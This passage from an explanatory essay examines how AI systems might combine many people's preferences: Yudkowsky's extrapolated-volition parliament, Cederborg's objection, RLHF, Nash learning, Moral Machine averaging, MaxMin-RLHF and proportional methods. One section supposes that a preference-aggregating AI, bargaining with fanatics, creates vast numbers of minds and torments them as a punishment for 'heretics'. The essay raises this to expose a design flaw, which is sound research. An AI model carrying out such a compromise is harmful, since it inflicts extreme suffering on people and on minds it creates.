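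Unlike the ten, animals have no delegates under Arbital's version of the plan, which extrapolates the volition of living humans only. People who care about animals can still use their own influence to protect them. According to Arbital, even a small group is likely to succeed if it feels strongly and everyone else gains little from hurting animals, but the group then has less influence left for anything else.

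Newberry and Ord argue that the parliament resists fanaticism, because a theory cannot gain more influence overall by treating more decisions as extremely important. This is true of M, because a delegate's bargaining power in this parliament depends on how badly its favourite option would hurt everyone else. M has one delegate out of 101, and the others will concede very little to avoid a 1-in-101 chance of losing 0.9 units each. They would concede no more if M stood to gain a billion units. The same is true of D, whose distress does not make the loss of the religion any worse for the believers.

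### What a cruel wish can buy

Thomas Cederborg used this fact to argue against the plan in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that everyone else is a heretic and deserves the worst possible punishment. If nobody bargains with them, their delegates vote for that punishment because the fanatics want it, not as a bluff to get a better deal.

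Let e be the fanatics' share of the delegates, and let K be the loss that the maximum punishment would inflict on each of the others. The others believe this punishment has a probability of e, so without a deal their expected loss is

e × K

They will therefore accept any certain loss smaller than that, so fanatics who want a crueller punishment can extract more. If one person in a million is a fanatic and K is a billion units, the others will each accept a loss of almost 1,000 units to remove the threat. If the fanatics wanted a punishment of only a million units, the others would each concede at most one unit.

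The delegates harm the people they represent by supporting a compromise to avoid a punishment that could not have happened. A punishment that attracts one vote in a million would never win the real vote, while the compromise certainly will because nearly everyone supports it.

In Cederborg's example of a severe compromise, the AI might create 10¹⁵ minds for every heretic, design them so that this heretic cares about them as much as possible, and torment them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics' delegates would still agree to this if the AI could think of a sufficiently worse punishment.

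The fanatics must also prefer the deal to the lottery. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one fanatic, whose favourite punishment would harm each of the others by 1,000 units. The others will each accept a guaranteed loss of up to 10 units, which is their expected loss in the lottery. If the fanatic's satisfaction is proportional to the harm, he will refuse any deal that harms them by less than 10, so no deal can benefit both sides, and he loses the real vote by 99 to 1. Cederborg's argument requires fanatics who would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one. If the fanatic's satisfaction is the square root of the harm, for example, he will accept any deal that harms them by more than 0.1, so any loss between 0.1 and 10 is a possible deal.

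Which deal the delegates reach depends on how they bargain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, examine a version of the Nash product that could settle this. Each party's gain is measured from a "disagreement point", which is what the party would get without a deal. The rule raises each gain to the power of that party's share of the delegates and picks the option with the largest product:

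(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is a party's utility from the deal, d is its utility at the disagreement point, and p is its share. If the fanatic bargains with the 99 and the lottery is the disagreement point, each of the 99 loses about 0.19 under this rule. That is close to the bottom of the range, so the fanatic gets much less than the others were willing to concede. But the settlement still grows in proportion to K. The fanatic would need to want a punishment of about 43,000 units to make each of the 99 lose 8 units, as H does to the ten.

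In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that Cederborg's objection was correct and gave a simpler version. Suppose 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and the others value heaven at 1, hell at -100 and nothing at 0. The lottery gives them a 99% chance of heaven and a 1% chance of hell, so it is worth 0.99 − 1, or -0.01, to each of them. They would rather have nothing at all, so the 1% can take the entire future in return for not creating hell.

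The note calls this more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator. Yudkowsky added that anyone who could not reliably notice such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out the plan. He also doubted that humans should attempt it at their present level of intelligence. Arbital had already advised against giving this goal to the first powerful AI anyone builds, and recommended a more limited task.

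### Would hatred survive extrapolation?

Cederborg assumes that some fanatics still want to punish heretics after extrapolation. Yudkowsky had argued in 2004 that better-informed people would agree more, because many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, poor reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have. He also thought hatreds tend to cancel out. The wishes of Belfast Catholics who hate Protestants conflict with those of Protestants who hate Catholics, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who loved everyone, reinforce each other.

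Extrapolation could well change what many fanatics want. Someone who wants heretics to suffer because a god commands it may stop wanting this after learning that the god doesn't exist. But a fanatic who thinks heretics deserve to suffer regardless of what any god commands has made no factual mistake that more knowledge could correct.

Opposing hatreds can cancel out under the coherence rules, where opposing wishes weaken each other, but not in the parliament with its imagined lottery, where each threat has its own chance of being carried out. Suppose two fanatics in a group of a hundred hate each other's religion, and each wants a punishment of 1,000 units for everyone else. The other 98 people expect to lose 20 units each, instead of 10 with only one fanatic, so they will concede more.

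Extrapolation would also have to convert almost everybody. With eight billion delegates, one remaining fanatic could make the others accept a loss of up to 1,000 units by wanting a punishment of eight trillion units. It is unclear whether an AI could inflict a punishment that large, but the calculation sets no limit on its size.

People who are confident that extrapolation removes such wishes might as well exclude them from the start, since they expect the same result. But Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that each added safeguard makes the plan more complicated and might rule out something that makes more sense than its designers realise. This is a fair objection to a long list of rights, but a less persuasive one to excluding a wish that could ruin everyone's future. Cederborg's own fix, the consent rule, removes the fanatics' threat before bargaining begins, if the heretics can refuse to let the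 wish to punish them count.

### Changing what happens without a deal

The fanatic's power also depends on what the delegates expect if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several such disagreement points for moral theories, and note that a party with little to gain from agreement bargains from a stronger position. The table applies two of these disagreement points, along with ordinary majority voting, to the fanatic and the 99. Everyone starts at 10, and the 99 would be content to stay there.

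| What delegates expect without a deal | Largest loss each of the 99 would accept | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|
| A randomly drawn ballot decides | 10 | The fanatic |
| Everyone gets their own worst outcome | 1,000 | The fanatic, even more |
| The AI does nothing | 0 | Anyone willing to block every improvement |
| The majority decides | 0 | Any solid majority |

Replacing the lottery with majority voting removes the fanatic's threat, but Cederborg notes that it would also let any solid majority, however narrow, do whatever it wanted to everyone else. A majority that believes in the lottery bargains with the ten because it thinks they have a 10% chance of getting their way. The 99 bargain with the fanatic for the same reason.

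Starting from inaction looks more promising, but it can leave the AI unable to do anything for anyone. One suggested repair keeps the random draw but allows only options that leave everybody at least as well off, by their own standards, as they would be without a superintelligent AI. The fanatic can no longer threaten anyone with punishment. But suppose he thinks that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics, and that a world shaped by an AI that neglects this duty is worse than a world with no powerful AI. If at least one heretic refuses to be punished, every option is unacceptable to either the fanatic or that heretic.

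Measuring from a world where the AI already exists but never acts might satisfy this fanatic, who would object to that world too. It would not satisfy someone who sees an inactive AI as harmless and objects only once it starts helping heretics. In a population of billions, a few people may hold each view. The designers could tell the AI to ignore objections to other people being spared or made happier, but they would then have to define those objections in advance, which would mean writing the kind of moral rule that Yudkowsky did not trust himself to write.

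## AI systems trained on many people's judgements

Nobody yet knows how to build the AI that Yudkowsky had in mind, but developers already train language models on the combined judgements of many people. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer they preferred.

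Utility here means how much a person values an answer, and the welfare figures from the worked case again stand in for it.

### From comparisons to a reward

In its basic form, the method has three steps:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. Developers collect many such choices from many raters.
2. A reward model learns to give each answer a number, called its reward. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that a rater prefers A to B is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)), where r_A and r_B are the two rewards. Training looks for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most likely.
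3. The developer trains the language model to give answers with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving far from its original behaviour.

Suppose 90% of raters prefer A to B. The formula fits this if A's reward is ln 9, or about 2.2, higher than B's. A system that only maximises reward will then always give A. It will also always give A if just 51% of raters prefer it, even though A's reward is then only 0.04 higher.

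The penalty can soften this result. If the original model gave A and B equally often and the penalty has a weight of 1, the trained model gives A 90% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, it gives B about once in 3.5 billion answers. So the minority's share of answers depends on a technical setting that developers may choose for other reasons.

If A is H and B is Q, and everyone always picks the option they prefer, H leads by 2.2 whether the ten fall to 2 or to -1,000, because the comparisons, like ballots, don't record the size of their loss.

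When there are three or more answers, the rewards rank them in the same order as the Borda count. That rule protected the minority in an earlier example because the majority ranked Q above a third option, R. But R could be a reworded copy of Q. Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbots may often produce near-identical answers, and adding such copies can change the winner under the Borda count. Whether a minority is protected could therefore depend on how many versions of each answer the raters saw.

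### What inconsistent choices reveal

Real raters are not perfectly consistent, and their inconsistency gives some information about how much they care. Someone who prefers A will sometimes pick B if the preference is slight, but rarely if they have a great deal at stake.

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each person their own Bradley-Terry model. When two answers have equal utility for a person, they pick each with probability one half. As the difference in utility grows, the probability that they pick the better answer rises and levels off near one.

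Suppose a person in the worked case picks the better option 73% of the time when the difference is ten units. Each of the ninety then picks H in 52.5% of comparisons. If H leaves the ten at 2, they pick Q 69% of the time, and H wins 50.3% of all comparisons. If H leaves them at -10, they pick Q 88% of the time, and H wins only 48.4%. The sum rule also ranks H higher in the first case and Q higher in the second.

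This works only because the raters are so inconsistent. If people pick the better option 73% of the time when it is better by one unit, H wins about 66% of comparisons no matter how much the ten lose. The ten already pick Q almost every time, so a greater loss would hardly change their choices. This limits each person's influence in the same way as a cap on gains and losses, so it stops M but does not protect a single victim.

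Inconsistent choices can protect the minority in Cederborg's 51% case. A majority that gains only 0.01 units from hurting the other 49 people will pick that option about half the time, while the 49 will almost never pick it. But a majority that follows a firm rule or ideology may pick it every time, even if its members gain very little.

### Bounds on lost welfare

Gölz and colleagues use these assumptions to study a training method's "distortion", the worst-case ratio of the best average utility any available policy could achieve to the average utility the method delivers. They assume that all utilities lie between 0 and 1, which rules out utility monsters.

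The results depend on β, a number that measures how consistently people choose. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

With β at 10, this is about 5, so the average may be only a fifth of what was possible, even with unlimited data.

The proof relies on a small minority with a lot at stake. Suppose answer S is worth 1 to each of 48 people and nothing to the other 952, while every other answer is worth 0.01 to each of the 952 and nothing to the 48. The total utility of S is 48, and that of any other answer is about 9.5. Yet with β at 10, S wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, and so does every other answer. Nothing in the data shows which answer matters so much to the 48. If each person made several comparisons, a method could look for people who always pick the same answer, but Gölz and colleagues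 show that many standard voting rules would still miss S.

Nash learning from human feedback is an alternative to RLHF that uses no single reward. It looks for a policy, meaning a mixture of answers, that no other policy would beat on average in head-to-head comparisons. Its distortion exactly matches the lower bound, so it is about 5 when β is 10. RLHF's distortion is then higher, but at most about 25 if the system can choose any answer.

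RLHF can do far worse when the system has to stay close to its original behaviour. In a version of the example with β at 10, nearly everyone values answer C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0, but three people in ten thousand value B at 1 and the other two answers at 0. Raters almost always compare A and B with C, and both nearly always lose. B loses slightly less often because of the three people, so it gets a higher reward than A. If the original model almost never gives C, the trained model has to choose between A and B, and it chooses B even though A's average utility is more than 300 times higher.

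A tiny group can dominate RLHF because of a quirk in the data, not because its members have enormous stakes. Nash learning avoids this failure, but its guarantee concerns only the average. If a majority of raters consistently prefers one answer to every alternative, a model trained with Nash learning will always pick that answer, provided nothing ties the model to its original behaviour.

### Averaging the Moral Machine

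In the Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues published in 2018, millions of people chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable accident involving a self-driving car, such as killing several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. Noothigattu and colleagues then proposed representing each person's preferences as a vector, a list of weights on features such as the number of pedestrians killed. They averaged everyone's vectors and used the result to score the outcomes.

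Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, tested this method on a simple population with a majority group and a minority group. Everyone in a group has the same vector, and all vectors have the same length. The angle between the two groups' vectors measures how much the groups disagree. If the possible outcomes are spread evenly in all directions, groups whose vectors are at right angles disagree about half of all choices, and groups whose vectors point in opposite directions disagree about all of them.

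When everyone is truthful, the minority wins a share of disputed choices equal to the angle between the average vector and the majority's vector, divided by the angle between the majority's and minority's vectors. The table gives this share for minorities of 10% and 40%.

| Angle between the groups | Disputed choices won by a 10% minority | Disputed choices won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 9.7% | 39.8% |
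| 90° | 7.0% | 37.4% |
| 150° | 2.3% | 25.5% |
| 170° | 0.7% | 11.0% |

The minority always wins less than its proportional share, and it does worst when the groups disagree most. When the two groups' vectors point in nearly opposite directions, adding the minority's smaller vector mostly shortens the majority's and barely turns it. Only the direction of the average affects the car's decisions, so the minority loses most of its influence.

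The groups can also misreport their preferences. The majority can choose a report that makes the average point where the majority wants, whatever the minority reports. Suppose a 10% minority is at right angles to the majority. If the majority reports a vector about 6.4° further away from the minority than its true one, the two reports average out to the majority's true preferences. The minority then wins none of the disputed choices, and no other report would help the minority.

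This outcome is an equilibrium, because neither group can do better by changing its report alone. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every disputed choice whenever such an equilibrium exists. There is no equilibrium if the groups are close to opposite, because each group then always has a reason to change its report in response to the other's. This happens when the angle between the groups is at least about 174° for a 10% minority, or about 138° for a 40% minority.

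The model lets people report any vector they like. Participants in the Moral Machine only chose between pairs of pictures, so steering the average precisely would have been much harder for them. Feffer and colleagues argue that members of a group don't need to coordinate, but they do need to know the group sizes and the direction of the average.

A group with extreme preferences can't dominate this average, because every vector is normalised to the same length. Without normalisation, a single person could report a vector a million times as long as anyone else's and determine the average almost entirely.

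Using the median is another way to limit exaggeration. Conitzer and colleagues imagine three people rating an answer out of ten. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. The third person can lower the average from 5 to 4 by reporting 0, but the median stays at 6. Unfortunately, the median would also stay at 6 if the answer were a catastrophe for the third person. In the two-group model, taking the median of each weight separately gives the majority every disputed choice, even when everyone is truthful.

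Feffer and colleagues also consider choosing one participant at random and following that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, and a 10% minority can expect to win 10% of disputed choices. Critics object that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everybody except the person chosen. The delegates to the parliament in Yudkowsky's plan only imagined a lottery, but this one is actually held, so a fanatic who wants to punish everyone has a real chance of being chosen.

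### Training for the worst-off group

More recent methods are designed to protect minorities directly. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues proposed MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group of raters and then trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. The goal resembles leximin, applied to groups instead of individuals.

Under this rule, a 10% minority can get its favourite answer much more than 10% of the time. Suppose two groups prefer different answers, and each gives its favourite a reward of 0 and the other answer -2.2. The best policy is to give each answer half the time, whatever the sizes of the groups, because any other mixture would leave one group worse off.

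A group with extreme reported preferences can dominate this method. If the minority scores its less favoured answer at -4.6 instead of -2.2, it gets its favourite 68% of the time, and at -200 it gets its favourite 99% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model produces a gap of 4.6 when just 99% of the group's choices favour the same answer, so a group that chooses consistently can seem to have enormous stakes in something its members barely care about.

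Comparisons also leave the zero point of each group's rewards undetermined. They show only the gaps between a group's rewards, so subtracting 5 from all of them would fit the group's choices just as well. But if the minority's rewards in the example are all 5 lower, the minority is always the worst-off group and gets its favourite answer every time. Finding the worst-off group therefore requires information about reward levels that the comparisons don't provide.

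*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF also produces worse answers for a minority as its share of the raters shrinks. A small group provides few comparisons, so the estimate of what it wants is less accurate. The proposed remedy is to learn traits that the groups share, so that the majority's data also improves the estimate for the minority. This should help if the groups mostly want similar things, but it can't supply missing evidence about preferences that only the minority has.

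*APPA* (2026) looks for a compromise between the average and the worst-off group. It gives more weight to groups that the model has served badly so far, and updates these weights during training. In tests with three small language models (about 3 billion parameters or fewer), it raised the worst-off group's score by up to 28% compared with averaging. In most of the tests, it also scored higher overall than training only for the worst-off group. But if a group's reported scores stay low whatever the model does, its weight should keep rising, so a group that is never satisfied may gain influence here as well.

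### Giving each group its share

Another approach is to give each group influence in proportion to its size. Choosing a participant at random does this, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to reproduce the result. Suppose half of a population ranks three answers ABC and the other half CBA. Every comparison between two answers is then a tie. The same is true if half rank them BAC and half CAB. The comparisons are identical in the two populations, even though A is the favourite of half the first and of nobody in the second.

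Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, work around this by finding the largest share of people who could like each answer best. If an answer gets only 30% support against some rival, at most 30% of people can like it best. They give each answer a probability in proportion to its lowest share of support in any comparison. With two answers and a split of 90 to 10, the system gives A 90% of the time and B 10%. In the example with three answers, each gets a probability of one third, so an answer that half the people like best gets two thirds of its fair share.

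Strength of feeling doesn't affect these probabilities, so people with extreme preferences get no extra influence. Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share w of the population can never raise the probability of its favourite answer above (w + 1)/2 by misreporting its preferences, which is 55% for a group of 10%. The limit is lower if outsiders dislike that answer, and falls to 10% for the same group if nobody outside it ever prefers the answer to any other.

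Proportional influence suits a system that answers many separate questions, because each group gets its preferred answer some of the time. It is much less suitable for a single irreversible decision. In the worked case, it would choose H with 90% probability. In the 51% case, it would hurt the minority with 51% probability, which is better for them than majority voting but still gives them little protection.

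Proportional shares also conflict with the Condorcet criterion, because always choosing the majority's favourite leaves no share for anyone else. Kim and colleagues include a setting that gradually moves the system from proportional shares to majority rule.

They tested this on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. They measured how often viewers would prefer the system's recommendation to a randomly chosen film, and how close each film came to its fair share of recommendations. The table gives the share for the film that did worst.

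| Method | Preferred to a random film | Lowest fraction of a fair share |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method | 59.9% | 0.49 |

The evidence from language models is weaker. In a test with invented preferences about colours, the proportional method gave the least well-represented colour only 9% of its fair share, while a standard method gave it almost nothing. In another test, on ordinary instructions, a different AI model made the comparisons and judged which group each answer suited. The proportional method raised the worst-represented group's fraction of its fair share from 0.38 to 0.50 when the groups differed in preferred style, but only from 0.13 to 0.14 when they differed in expertise.

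A developer could also offer several systems instead of one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026) studies how to reduce many people's rankings to a small set that represents them proportionally. Conitzer and colleagues compare offering several systems to friends splitting up for dinner instead of forcing a minority to eat somewhere they hate. They add that a national government may need one system for everybody, and that separate AI systems with different goals could come into conflict. Separate systems also can't help a minority if the majority wants to harm it.

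### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these methods assume that a system should satisfy some combination of people's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject that goal in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. The usual theoretical argument for it is Harsanyi's theorem, but they doubt that a single utility function can represent even one person's values, or that anyone can compare such functions between people without a further moral argument.

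Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that a rater's choice may not express the kind of preference that matters. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that reproduces copyrighted stories, but this does not settle whether the model should reproduce them. If most raters don't notice antisemitic tropes or sexually demeaning images, a system trained on their judgements will almost certainly cause harm. For cases like these, they suggest giving copyright holders a veto, choosing raters from the groups most affected, or even giving all the weight to the person who objects most strongly.

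The last suggestion would protect a minority that other raters overlook, but it would also give D, who is horrified by other people's religion, complete control. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer it as a practical tool rather than a general principle, and think developers should judge such rules by whether they lead to acceptable results.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mainly propose aligning each system with standards for its particular role. For example, an assistant should help its user without harming others, and a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. The people affected would negotiate these standards, and in a more demanding version, each standard would need a justification that nobody could reasonably reject. They think this is more realistic than a single AI that maximises everyone's combined preferences, because no developer has an incentive to build such an AI and it would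 concentrate enormous power. In *Justice After Identity*, Neuman (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence about what a system should do but not as the final standard, since a discriminatory policy can be popular.

Conitzer and colleagues had argued earlier in 2024 for improving aggregation instead of abandoning it. Since training already combines people's preferences, they want developers to choose the rule for combining them openly. One proposal is to have a jury rank the answers to each prompt, then combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule. Another is to train a model to predict how different people would rate an answer, then combine the predicted ratings of a representative sample of everyone affected.

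Some developers already train models on a written list of principles, known as a constitution, but somebody has to decide who contributes to the list and how to settle disagreements about it. In defence of negotiated standards, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people will find it easier to agree on a few principles than on a ranking of every outcome, and that separate systems can serve those who disagree as long as they do not seriously harm others.

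This is persuasive for most everyday uses of AI. It is less persuasive when a majority wants a standard that harms a minority, because the two groups can't easily separate. If the standard needs everyone's actual consent, D can block it as easily as the minority can. If the standard only has to be one that nobody could reasonably reject, someone has to decide whose objections are reasonable, as with laws against offence.
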